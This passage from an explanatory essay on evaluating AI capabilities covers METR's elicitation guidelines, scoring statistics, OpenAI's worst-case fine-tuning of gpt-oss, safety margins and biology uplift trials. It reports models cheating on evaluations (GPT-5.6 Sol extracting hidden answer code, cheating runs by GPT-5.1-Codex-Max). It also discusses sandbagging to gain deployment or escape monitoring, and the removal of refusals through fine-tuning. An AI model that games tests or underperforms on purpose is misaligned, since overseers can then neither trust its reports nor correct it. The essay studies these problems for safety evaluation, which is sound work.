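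Refusals raise a separate question about motivation, but METR puts them with the spurious failures because a little fine-tuning is likely to remove them.

### How METR tells the failures apart

Bugs always count as spurious failures. Bad habits are harder to classify, and METR gives three criteria for calling them spurious. An attentive person with no specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the mistake. It should be possible to train GPT-4 to recognise it accurately. The mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction.

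If a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, the failure is spurious, because a single instruction could correct it. No single instruction would correct a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will use, so that failure is real. Not knowing today's date is also spurious, because evaluators can put the date in every prompt, but lacking a fact that matters for only one task is a real failure.

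When the browsing tool misreads a website, METR counts this as a tradeoff rather than a bug. Adding special code for one awkward site would tune the agent to that task without making it better at browsing.

Some failures are hard to classify. METR lists giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff, so two reviewers could reasonably classify the same transcript differently. The GPT-4 criterion is also dated. Newer models can probably recognise many reasoning errors that GPT-4 would have missed, so using one of them as the judge could reclassify some real failures as spurious.

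### One hundred runs and three scores

Suppose a company runs an agent on 100 test tasks, once each. It succeeds 30 times. Reviewers read the 70 failed runs and classify 28 as spurious failures, 12 as tradeoffs and 30 as real. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every failed run counts as a failure | 30% |
| Spurious failures count as successes | 58% |
| Spurious failures and tradeoffs count as successes | 70% |

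If the company's threshold for adding safeguards is 50%, the scoring rule determines whether it must add them. METR's guidelines allow either 58% or 70%, as long as the evaluators decide how to treat tradeoffs while they are still working on the development set. If they decide not to excuse tradeoffs, they must first make a reasonable attempt to fix them on that set.

METR permits several corrections. Evaluators can count the run as a success, fix the cause of the failure and run the task again, or patch the mistake and let the agent continue from that point. Counting the run as a success takes less effort, but it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong.

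METR tested this assumption on a small scale when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classified 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion its reasoning did not support. For each run, METR went back to the point of failure and sampled new actions until it got one without this mistake, and it repeated this whenever the mistake recurred.

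The agent then succeeded in four of the ten runs. Three of the other six failed because the agent kept repeating nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens. At the same success rate, about 11 of the 28 spurious failures in the invented example would become successes, for a score of 41% instead of 58%.

Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, since four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Rerunning failed tasks also adds successes even if the fix does nothing. If each of the 28 runs had a 30% chance of success on a new attempt, rerunning them would add about 8 successes. To measure a fix's effect, evaluators should also rerun some of the failed tasks without it.

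### The dispute over o1

The problem became public when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. METR had tested an earlier version and found that it did about as well as people given two hours per task. OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, included METR's estimate that around 70% of the observed failures were probably spurious. These failures remained after METR had adapted its scaffold to the model. METR lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training, and the model often failed to use its tools correctly.

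The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that such a result couldn't show that the model was safe. He argued that if 70% of the failures were spurious, removing even some of them would greatly improve performance, and o1 might soon match people given four hours or more. He feared that the same mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous model because it had underestimated the model's capability. These tests gave only a lower bound on capability, which isn't enough for a safety decision that depends on an upper bound.

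METR agreed that its result was not a good upper bound on what further work could achieve. It had also written that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the capabilities of two earlier models in the series, o1-preview and o1-mini.

The size of the leap is less certain. The 70% is a share of the failures, so its effect on the score depends on how many runs failed. If an agent failed half of 100 runs, 35 of the failures would be spurious. Rescuing all 35 would raise the score from 50% to 85%, but rescuing four in ten of them, as in the GPT-4o experiment, would raise it to only 64%. Even a 14-point gain is large enough to matter for a safety threshold.

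### Choosing the best set-up by luck

As with the thirty prompts mentioned earlier, the best of many results on the test set is partly luck, and the size of the error depends on the number of set-ups and tasks. Suppose evaluators try ten set-ups that are equally good, each with a true success rate of 40%, on the same 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

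The highest of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the evaluators can expect to report

40 + 1.54 × 6.9 ≈ 51%

On 50 new tasks, the winning set-up would average 40% again. The inflation grows with the number of set-ups and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equally good set-ups tried | Expected best score on 50 tasks | Expected best score on 200 tasks |
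|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 42% |
| 10 | 51% | 45% |
| 100 | 57% | 49% |

These figures are for scores that vary independently. Set-ups built around the same model tend to succeed on the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best of ten on 50 tasks would average about 48%.

Choosing the winner on the development set keeps this inflation out of the final score, so it is normal for the test score to be lower than the development score. In the example, the winner would average 51% on the development set and 40% on the test set, even though nobody had tuned it to particular tasks. METR treats a development score much higher than the test score as a red flag, especially if the agent also fails in different ways on the two sets.

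METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, includes an extreme case of choosing the best result. To find the longest time horizon its tasks could measure, METR scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This agent's time horizon at 50% success was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Part of this gain may be genuine, because different agents have different strengths. But METR warned that the method picks whichever agent got "luckiest" on each task, and it didn't think anyone could build an agent that came close with one attempt per task.

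The AI Security Institute's protocol guards against this kind of error through experimental design. Researchers first establish a baseline for measuring improvement. They specify the type of analysis they will do and run a small pilot study. They also check that no test material has leaked into the elicitation data, and allow for differences between the two sets of tasks.

The institute's researchers report negative results, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These results also help readers judge a high score, because a 51% means less if nine other set-ups scored lower. The protocol also covers finding and fixing "egregious failures" and trying every prompting technique that might help, so it also addresses the risk of understating a model's capability. METR's guidelines give more detail on which failures to excuse.

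The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has since adopted a similar approach. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) refers evaluators to the institute's protocol for splitting the tasks three ways: two to five for exploring the model's behaviour, 70 to 80% for tuning their methods, and 20 to 30% for the final score. The document describes tuning on the tasks used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also calls for evaluators to record the settings they discarded and why.

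Setting tasks aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. If 25 of 100 tasks remain for the final run and the true success rate is 40%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since evaluators with a very large set of tasks don't need to use most of it for tuning. Its formal scope excludes agents, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

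### Red flags and the final declaration

METR's guidelines call for checking for signs of problems after the test runs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or a lucky guess may be enough to score well. Success rates should also fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest that an agent can pass them by guessing.

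METR is stricter about removing successes than about excusing failures, because a company may want a low score on a dangerous ability. A score that drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs is a sign of gaming. If evaluators think a task was too easy, they should alter it and run it again only if it has a clear bug or people repeating it find it much easier than the original human testers did. If they suspect the model memorised a solution, they need specific evidence beyond a high score, such as long verbatim quotations from the solution.

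The evaluators also apply the whole procedure to a reference model such as GPT-4 and check that the result is reasonable. METR planned to publish an expected score once it had completed a full trial. It also suggests a harder, optional check, in which evaluators run the procedure on a password-locked model. The final score should be no lower than it would be without the lock.

Finally, the evaluators explain why each unsuccessful test run failed, so an outsider can check whether they were right to count it. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They don't have to rule out that a team trying a hundred strategies would find one that works. In METR's accompanying protocol, the test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. The guidelines suggest checking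 the declaration afterwards by having another team try, which would be a much better test of the evaluators' judgement than the declaration.

### How evaluators handle failures now

METR's *Resources* lists the labour of finding and correcting failures as a weakness of the guidelines, and evaluators now use language models for much of the log reading. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. The team includes researchers from AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

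In their example, an agent did worse than expected on 40 computer security challenges. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that it had sometimes declined to take important steps. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed refusals that used other wording. They then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. One category was for runs in which the agent refused at first but then made real progress. A search for the first refusal would have misclassified these runs.

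Dubois and colleagues advise checking such a classifier against human labels, including on transcripts it didn't flag. They also recommend looking at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because these may have used an unintended shortcut.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a language model checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, of which human reviewers confirmed 14. METR counted these 14 as failures, which reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also read failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Leaving them out would have raised the official figure of 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR reported this only as a check. It called the procedure "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

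Both decisions lowered the official figure, and reversing them would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. Under the 2024 guidelines, evaluators should correct failures caused by faults in a task, which would have favoured a higher score on the broken tasks. METR's choice made little difference to the comparison with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5, whose time horizon also rose by about 28% without the seven tasks.

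METR now also asks the developer to provide part of the final declaration. OpenAI assured METR that relevant abilities had not been artificially suppressed, and that METR had received any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. These assurances address the kind of gap METR faced with o1, but METR did not independently verify them. In a progress report, METR (2025) wrote that OpenAI's answers to the new checklist had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

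Evaluators can sometimes test a suspected spurious failure directly. In February 2026, a researcher at METR (2026) worried that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was running short of tokens in the company's scaffold, Claude Code, because its time horizon had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget. He quadrupled the budget to 32 million tokens. In preliminary results, the time horizon barely changed, so he concluded that the limit probably wasn't a major factor.

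Successes can be harder to classify than failures. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
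|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting these runs as failures treats Sol as unable to solve the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes treats it as able to. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for estimating a long time horizon, and the resulting 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. To find out whether Sol could do these tasks honestly, evaluators would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

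## Whose effort the result should stand for

Evaluators need to decide whose use of the model the score should represent before they decide which failures to disregard and how much effort to put into elicitation. Some refusals can stop someone using a chat window, but an engineer with a copy of the weights could remove them with a little fine-tuning.

The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can get. They also differ in how much time they have and what access to the model. There is no standard list of users, but evaluators might reasonably assume something like this:

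| Who the score stands for | Skill | Time and computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Can ask clear questions | Minutes or hours, within the product's limits | The released product with its safeguards |
| Lone attacker | Can follow published methods, but may know little about the subject | Months of spare time, perhaps thousands of dollars | The released product, or any model with public weights |
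| Well-funded group | Machine-learning engineers and subject experts | Months of full-time work, millions of dollars | Public or stolen weights |
| Developer | Built the model and has the best private methods | Limited mainly by its own schedule | Weights, training software and a helpful-only version |
| Everyone who may improve the model later | Includes methods that nobody has invented yet | No fixed limit | Public weights, or whatever access the company goes on selling |

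A user who can do everything another user can do can score at least as high. A test that assumes little effort therefore gives a lower bound on what users who put in more effort could achieve. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, tested 27 models by sending each prompt once, without retrying after a refusal. It describes all its figures as lower bounds because an ordinary user would start pressing the model within minutes of a refusal.

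An upper limit on what a stronger user can get from a model also applies to a weaker user, but only if the weaker user has no methods that the stronger one lacks. Often the weaker user does have such methods. For example, a hobbyist who has downloaded a model can retrain it freely, while a rich group attacking a model on a company's servers can't. Similarly, a developer's engineers may know every technique for improving a model's answers but miss errors in its laboratory advice that a biologist would notice immediately.

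### Comparing evaluators with attackers

Human-bounding elicitation requires a team at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. As long as the model and its surroundings stay the same, evaluators can check this mostly by comparing labour and skill. Suppose a company worried about terrorists who work alone hires 100 full-time contractors to attack its model. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who would try, and each is probably more skilled. New techniques don't invalidate the comparison if researchers publish them, because the contractors can read the same papers.

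Headcount can mislead if the attackers have more time. Five people working full-time for a month put in about 800 hours. One person who spends ten hours a week on a model for two years puts in more than 1,000. Outside evaluators often have less than a month. The non-profit SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio did have better access than customers get, including a version without biological safeguards.

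No team can match the efforts of the whole research community, because thousands of people look for better methods and everyone benefits when one of them publishes. If each of 1,000 hobbyists independently had a 0.5% chance of finding a technique that the evaluators missed, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of them would succeed.

One response is to set a ceiling only for a limited period. Evaluators treat current methods as fixed and rerun the tests as scaffolds and fine-tuning improve. They can also forecast those improvements. If a new technique takes the model past a danger threshold, the company can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. Tests have to be frequent enough that methods don't improve much between them, so the retesting intervals that companies promise matter.

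### When anyone can copy the weights

Retesting protects people only while the company controls the model. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, and the company can't change those copies if a later test finds a dangerous ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button". The same problem arises if the weights are stolen.

Publication also makes the differences between users matter less, because an ordinary user may benefit from work she could never have done herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and is more concerned about highly motivated attackers. But one skilled person can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else, as people have already done with many open-weight models.

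Before releasing a model's weights, a company therefore has to estimate the effect of other people's later work on the model. OpenAI tried this in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of its two gpt-oss models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and computer security, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch.

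The researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. One set of training tasks was laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's model o3 had inserted mistakes. gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes.

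For computer security, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The model still beat o3 by only one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also remained below expert level at finding mistakes in protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which is for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open-weight model, with browsing.

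The security training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose the best of several possible actions each added at most four points.

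Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Whether an attacker could make that many attempts depends on the target. Someone searching public source code for flaws might well be able to, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are fairly good evidence of what a well-funded group could have done with the model in 2025, but Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have missed its best performance. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not train the model on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably makes gpt-oss's advantage over them look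 bigger than it was.

Comparing each new model with those already available can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten releases scores 3 points higher than the last, no single increase looks important, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", which METR considered only partly addressed.

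METR's review also points out that the study's "worst case" did not cover, for example, a biology start-up doing major retraining of gpt-oss and releasing the result for others to build on. The study estimated what one well-funded attacker could do and left out improvements others might make to the model later.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of several open-weight models in which removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Attackers with far less than a million dollars could therefore carry out that part of OpenAI's procedure. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examines leaving dangerous material out of the original training data as a possible defence. The filtering was effective in protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

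Open-weight models have also become more capable. TechInformed reports a test by government agencies in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. OpenAI had used different simulated networks, so the scores can't be compared directly. Still, the weak results of gpt-oss are a poor guide to what a newer open-weight model can do.

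### How much later work might add

Evaluators can add a safety margin to the score or subtract it from the threshold for action. To choose the size of the margin, they need to know how much a model usually improves with further work.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put different techniques on a common scale, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. They start with the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, then apply a technique such as a better prompt and measure the score again. Next, they estimate how much computing, C′, it would take to train a model that reached the higher score without the technique. The gain is

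CEG = C′ / C

In one case, using 200 times as much training compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the checker that chose among the model's answers added 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the better checker helped as much as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The costs of the techniques varied widely:

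| Technique | Estimated gain | Cost of extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each run, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Software that explores many courses of action and learns from failures | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
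| Generating 100 answers and choosing one with a trained checker | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Each estimate applies only to certain benchmarks. Many of the figures are lower bounds, so the 20 in the common summary "5 to 20 times" is not a maximum. Some may also be too high. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers have an incentive to choose tests on which their own technique does well. If more computing hardly improves performance on a test, even a small improvement from a technique produces an enormous estimate. One calculation gave a factor of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues say that some of their estimates of this kind seem implausibly high.

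The gains also vary with model size, and evaluators can't multiply the gains from separate techniques to get the combined gain. Two techniques that each give a 5-fold gain may fix many of the same mistakes, in which case using both would give much less than a 25-fold gain.

In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, METR (2024) ran its own experiment on 195 moderately easy tasks for software agents. It first tested three versions of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold. The original model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. So OpenAI's further training helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

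METR then tried to improve on the 30% with its own methods. It added tools for browsing and editing files, changed the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to dramatically improve a model that has already been competently trained as an agent.

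METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service, and it left out some obvious techniques. The 25-point gain from OpenAI's training may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two finding prompts for the original model. METR also chose tasks that it expected to be informative for agents at about this level, which could exaggerate the differences between the agents.

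Newer measurements exist, but they are harder to turn into a general margin. METR (2026) reports studying how different scaffolds affect its time-horizon estimates. OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 cover a single test. Eli and Joel tried to forecast future compute-equivalent gains, but they warn that their work contains a lot of guesswork. There seems to be no broad update of the 2023 survey, and the AI Security Institute's protocol still gives the range of five to twenty times.

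### Applying a safety margin

Suppose the company that built Model M has a new model, Model N, which crashes 38 of the 100 test programs in the scaffold. The company must add safeguards at 50. Its earlier models gained about 12 points on this test for every tenfold increase in training computing. (All these figures are invented.) If the company expects later elicitation to be worth a fivefold increase, the margin is

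12 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 8 points

and the adjusted score is 46. If it expects a twentyfold increase, the margin is about 16 points and the adjusted score is 54. The decision about safeguards then depends on which end of the 2023 range the company chooses.

A company can also build the margin into its scoring rule. Davidson and colleagues cite a rule that Anthropic used in 2023. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

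A margin measured on one model may be wrong for another. METR's results suggest that a model with no training as an agent needs a much larger margin than one with such training. The right margin also depends on the model's starting score. If all the tasks were equally difficult, then on the standard curve relating ability to success, the improvement that takes a model from 30% to 38% would take a model at 5% to only 7%, and a model at 50% to 59%. An evaluator who always added 8 points would therefore overestimate the effect in some cases and underestimate it in others.

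Methods also change. Adding METR's 8 points to the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness would have put the ceiling at about 71%, well below the 99.9% the model reached in the other harness. A margin has to last only until the next test if the model is on a company's own servers, but it has to last as long as people use the model if the weights are public, which is a good reason to make it larger in that case.

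### Trials that observe what people achieve

Margins and comparisons with attackers both rest on assumptions about what people could do. In a human uplift trial, researchers instead compare how well people perform a task with and without a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the uplift ratio as

U = performance with the model / performance without it

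They recommend also testing the model alone, to show whether the person adds anything to what it can do.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned participants to two groups, one with ordinary internet access and one that could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally detect dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

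Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with the models reducing success by about three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

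Other results from the trial were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

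Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so a safety trial needs at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of such an effect. The trial's upper limits are well below that, so it is evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. But a doubling might matter if many people are trying, and the trial can't rule that out.

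The participants often failed to get the best out of the models. The models could usefully read images, but 40% of the group never uploaded one. In molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

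Language models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without. Novices with language models also beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. This comparison depends on effort too, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

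Even in this study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for one test of practical virology, on which experts averaged 22%, novices with language models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. Part of that difference may come from the models being newer than the ones the novices used, but a score for the model alone can still greatly overstate what a novice would get from it.

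Hong and colleagues' null result is weak evidence about skilled users, because the trial didn't include any. A trained biologist might benefit more than a novice, because she could recognise an incorrect DNA sequence, ask better follow-up questions and carry out the physical steps competently, or she might benefit less, because she already knows much of what the model would tell her. Within the trial, previous biology experience made no detectable difference to how much participants benefited, but they all had little experience, and the analysis covered only cell culture.

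A well-funded group could also use specialist software, a better scaffold or a fine-tuned model, none of which the participants had. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial is most informative about novices using the ordinary chat products of 2025. To learn what experts would gain, researchers would have to randomly assign trained biologists to do suitably difficult tasks with or without the models.

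## Whether to measure capability apart from motivation

A novice who wants to make a virus already has a motive and needs only help from a language model. Evaluators who worry about such people have reason to measure what a model can do apart from its tendency to refuse or give up. But an AI agent doing routine work for a company may cause harm without anyone intending it. If the agent switches off a security alert, the problem is its tendency to do such things, which a test designed to remove the effect of its tendencies will miss.

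"Motivation" here means whatever determines whether a model uses a skill, how long it keeps going and what it aims at. The word doesn't imply that the model has feelings or wishes.

### Four ways motivation affects a score

A model may refuse a task on ethical grounds or falsely claim that it can't do it, for example by insisting that it can't use the internet. METR's elicitation guidelines count both as spurious failures. Neither limits what someone who can fine-tune the model could get from it. But even a helpful-only model might be reluctant to do a dangerous task and do it poorly instead of declining, which evaluators could easily mistake for a lack of skill.

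A model may also stop too early. METR's guidelines use "laziness" for doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, or for describing the work instead of doing it. They count this as a spurious failure too, along with waiting for approval that nobody will give. But persistence also takes judgement, and the guidelines list pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long as a tradeoff. A rough test is to tell the model to continue. If it then finishes the task, it had the skill, but if it keeps repeating steps that have already failed, more persistence won't help.

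Sandbagging is harder to correct because the failures look genuine. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report gives two broad reasons why a model might sandbag. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which could lower its score on a test of deception, for example. Or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing monitoring. A person could also instruct it to underperform. In all these cases the model still has the skill, so its failure doesn't show a lack of capability.

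Evaluators can exclude refusals from a score because refusals are visible in the results. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, refuses in 10 and fails in 50. Excluding the refusals gives 40 out of 90, or 44%. If 15 of the 50 failures were sandbagging, excluding those too would give 40 out of 75, or 53%, but evaluators couldn't tell from the results that those runs should be excluded.

Cheating can raise a score. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to do better on the evaluation without solving the task as intended. A successful cheat shows ability, since finding and exploiting a flaw takes skill, but it may not be the ability that the task's author wanted to measure.

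### The case for separating them

Two very different models can get the same score on a test that mixes skill with willingness. One model might attempt 25% of dangerous tasks and succeed in 80% of its attempts, while another attempts every task and succeeds in 20%. Both score 20%. But the first would score up to 80% if somebody removed its refusals, so its developer has to protect the weights from theft and control who can fine-tune the model. Those precautions matter much less for the second model, because it has no refusals to remove.

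OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed that a well-funded attacker could make this kind of change. If developers worry instead that a model will do harm unprompted, they need other safeguards, such as monitoring its actions, limiting its permissions or changing its training.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gives another reason to measure capability apart from motivation in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He thinks evaluators can measure what a model can do more reliably than what it would do by default. What they must assume depends on the kind of test. If they only give the model tasks, they must assume it isn't gaming the test. If they train it with rewards, they must assume it will sometimes try the behaviour they want to reward. If they train it on demonstrations, they need only assume that it can't interfere with its own training. Hubinger expects this interference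 to be so hard that evaluators can probably rely on training with demonstrations until models are well beyond human ability.

This solution works only for capability. Once evaluators have trained a model to do a task, its success is no longer evidence of what it would have done without the training. Hubinger concluded that measuring a model's alignment, which is roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend, would require understanding its internal workings, and he knew of no reliable way to assess how good that understanding was. Until then, he thought capability tests would mostly be enough, because models at the time generally couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they were motivated to.

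When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it concentrated on capability because it thought limited capability did more than alignment to prevent catastrophic loss of control with current models. But it expected alignment to matter more as models improve.

One reader of Hubinger's post objected that it may be unsafe to train a very powerful model on dangerous tasks before anyone has checked its alignment, and that nobody knows when models will become that powerful. Hubinger replied that the training is safe if evaluators have a strong reason to think the model can't interfere with it. Evaluators would then need to know something about the model's motivation, or its ability to act on it, to run the capability test safely, though they had hoped to set such questions aside.

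A company that skips the question of motivation because its model is too weak to do serious harm needs an upper bound on the model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluation methods can't establish one.

### The case against

Evaluators need to know whether a model was trying before they can remove motivation from its score. Harding and Sharadin infer this from behaviour, so they would count a model whose sums are always one too low as trying to add. But a model that could add correctly and deliberately took one off each answer would give the same results, so evaluators could not tell from those outputs whether a model lacked the skill or the willingness to add correctly.

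People who favor measuring capability apart from motivation can reply that training often removes underperformance without anyone having to diagnose it, as it did in the auditing games run by Taylor and colleagues. Training is enough for a company that only needs to know how dangerous a model could become, but it doesn't show whether the model was holding back.

Another objection is that training produces a model's skills and dispositions together, in the same weights, so there may be no natural boundary between them. For example, in METR's guidelines, submitting an answer without checking it is a spurious failure, doing mental arithmetic when the model could have run code is a tradeoff, and getting distracted from the goal is a real failure. In a person, we might call all three bad habits, but METR distinguishes them by how easily someone could correct them across many tasks.

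Evaluators may only need to know how much effort it would take to change a model's behavior. To find out what a criminal could get from a model, for example, they can ask how much effort the criminal would need, without deciding whether the behavior reflects a lack of skill or of motivation. The drawback is that a model's measured capability can change even when its weights haven't. A failure that takes a research team months to fix today may take an afternoon to fix next year, and it would then stop counting against the model's capability.

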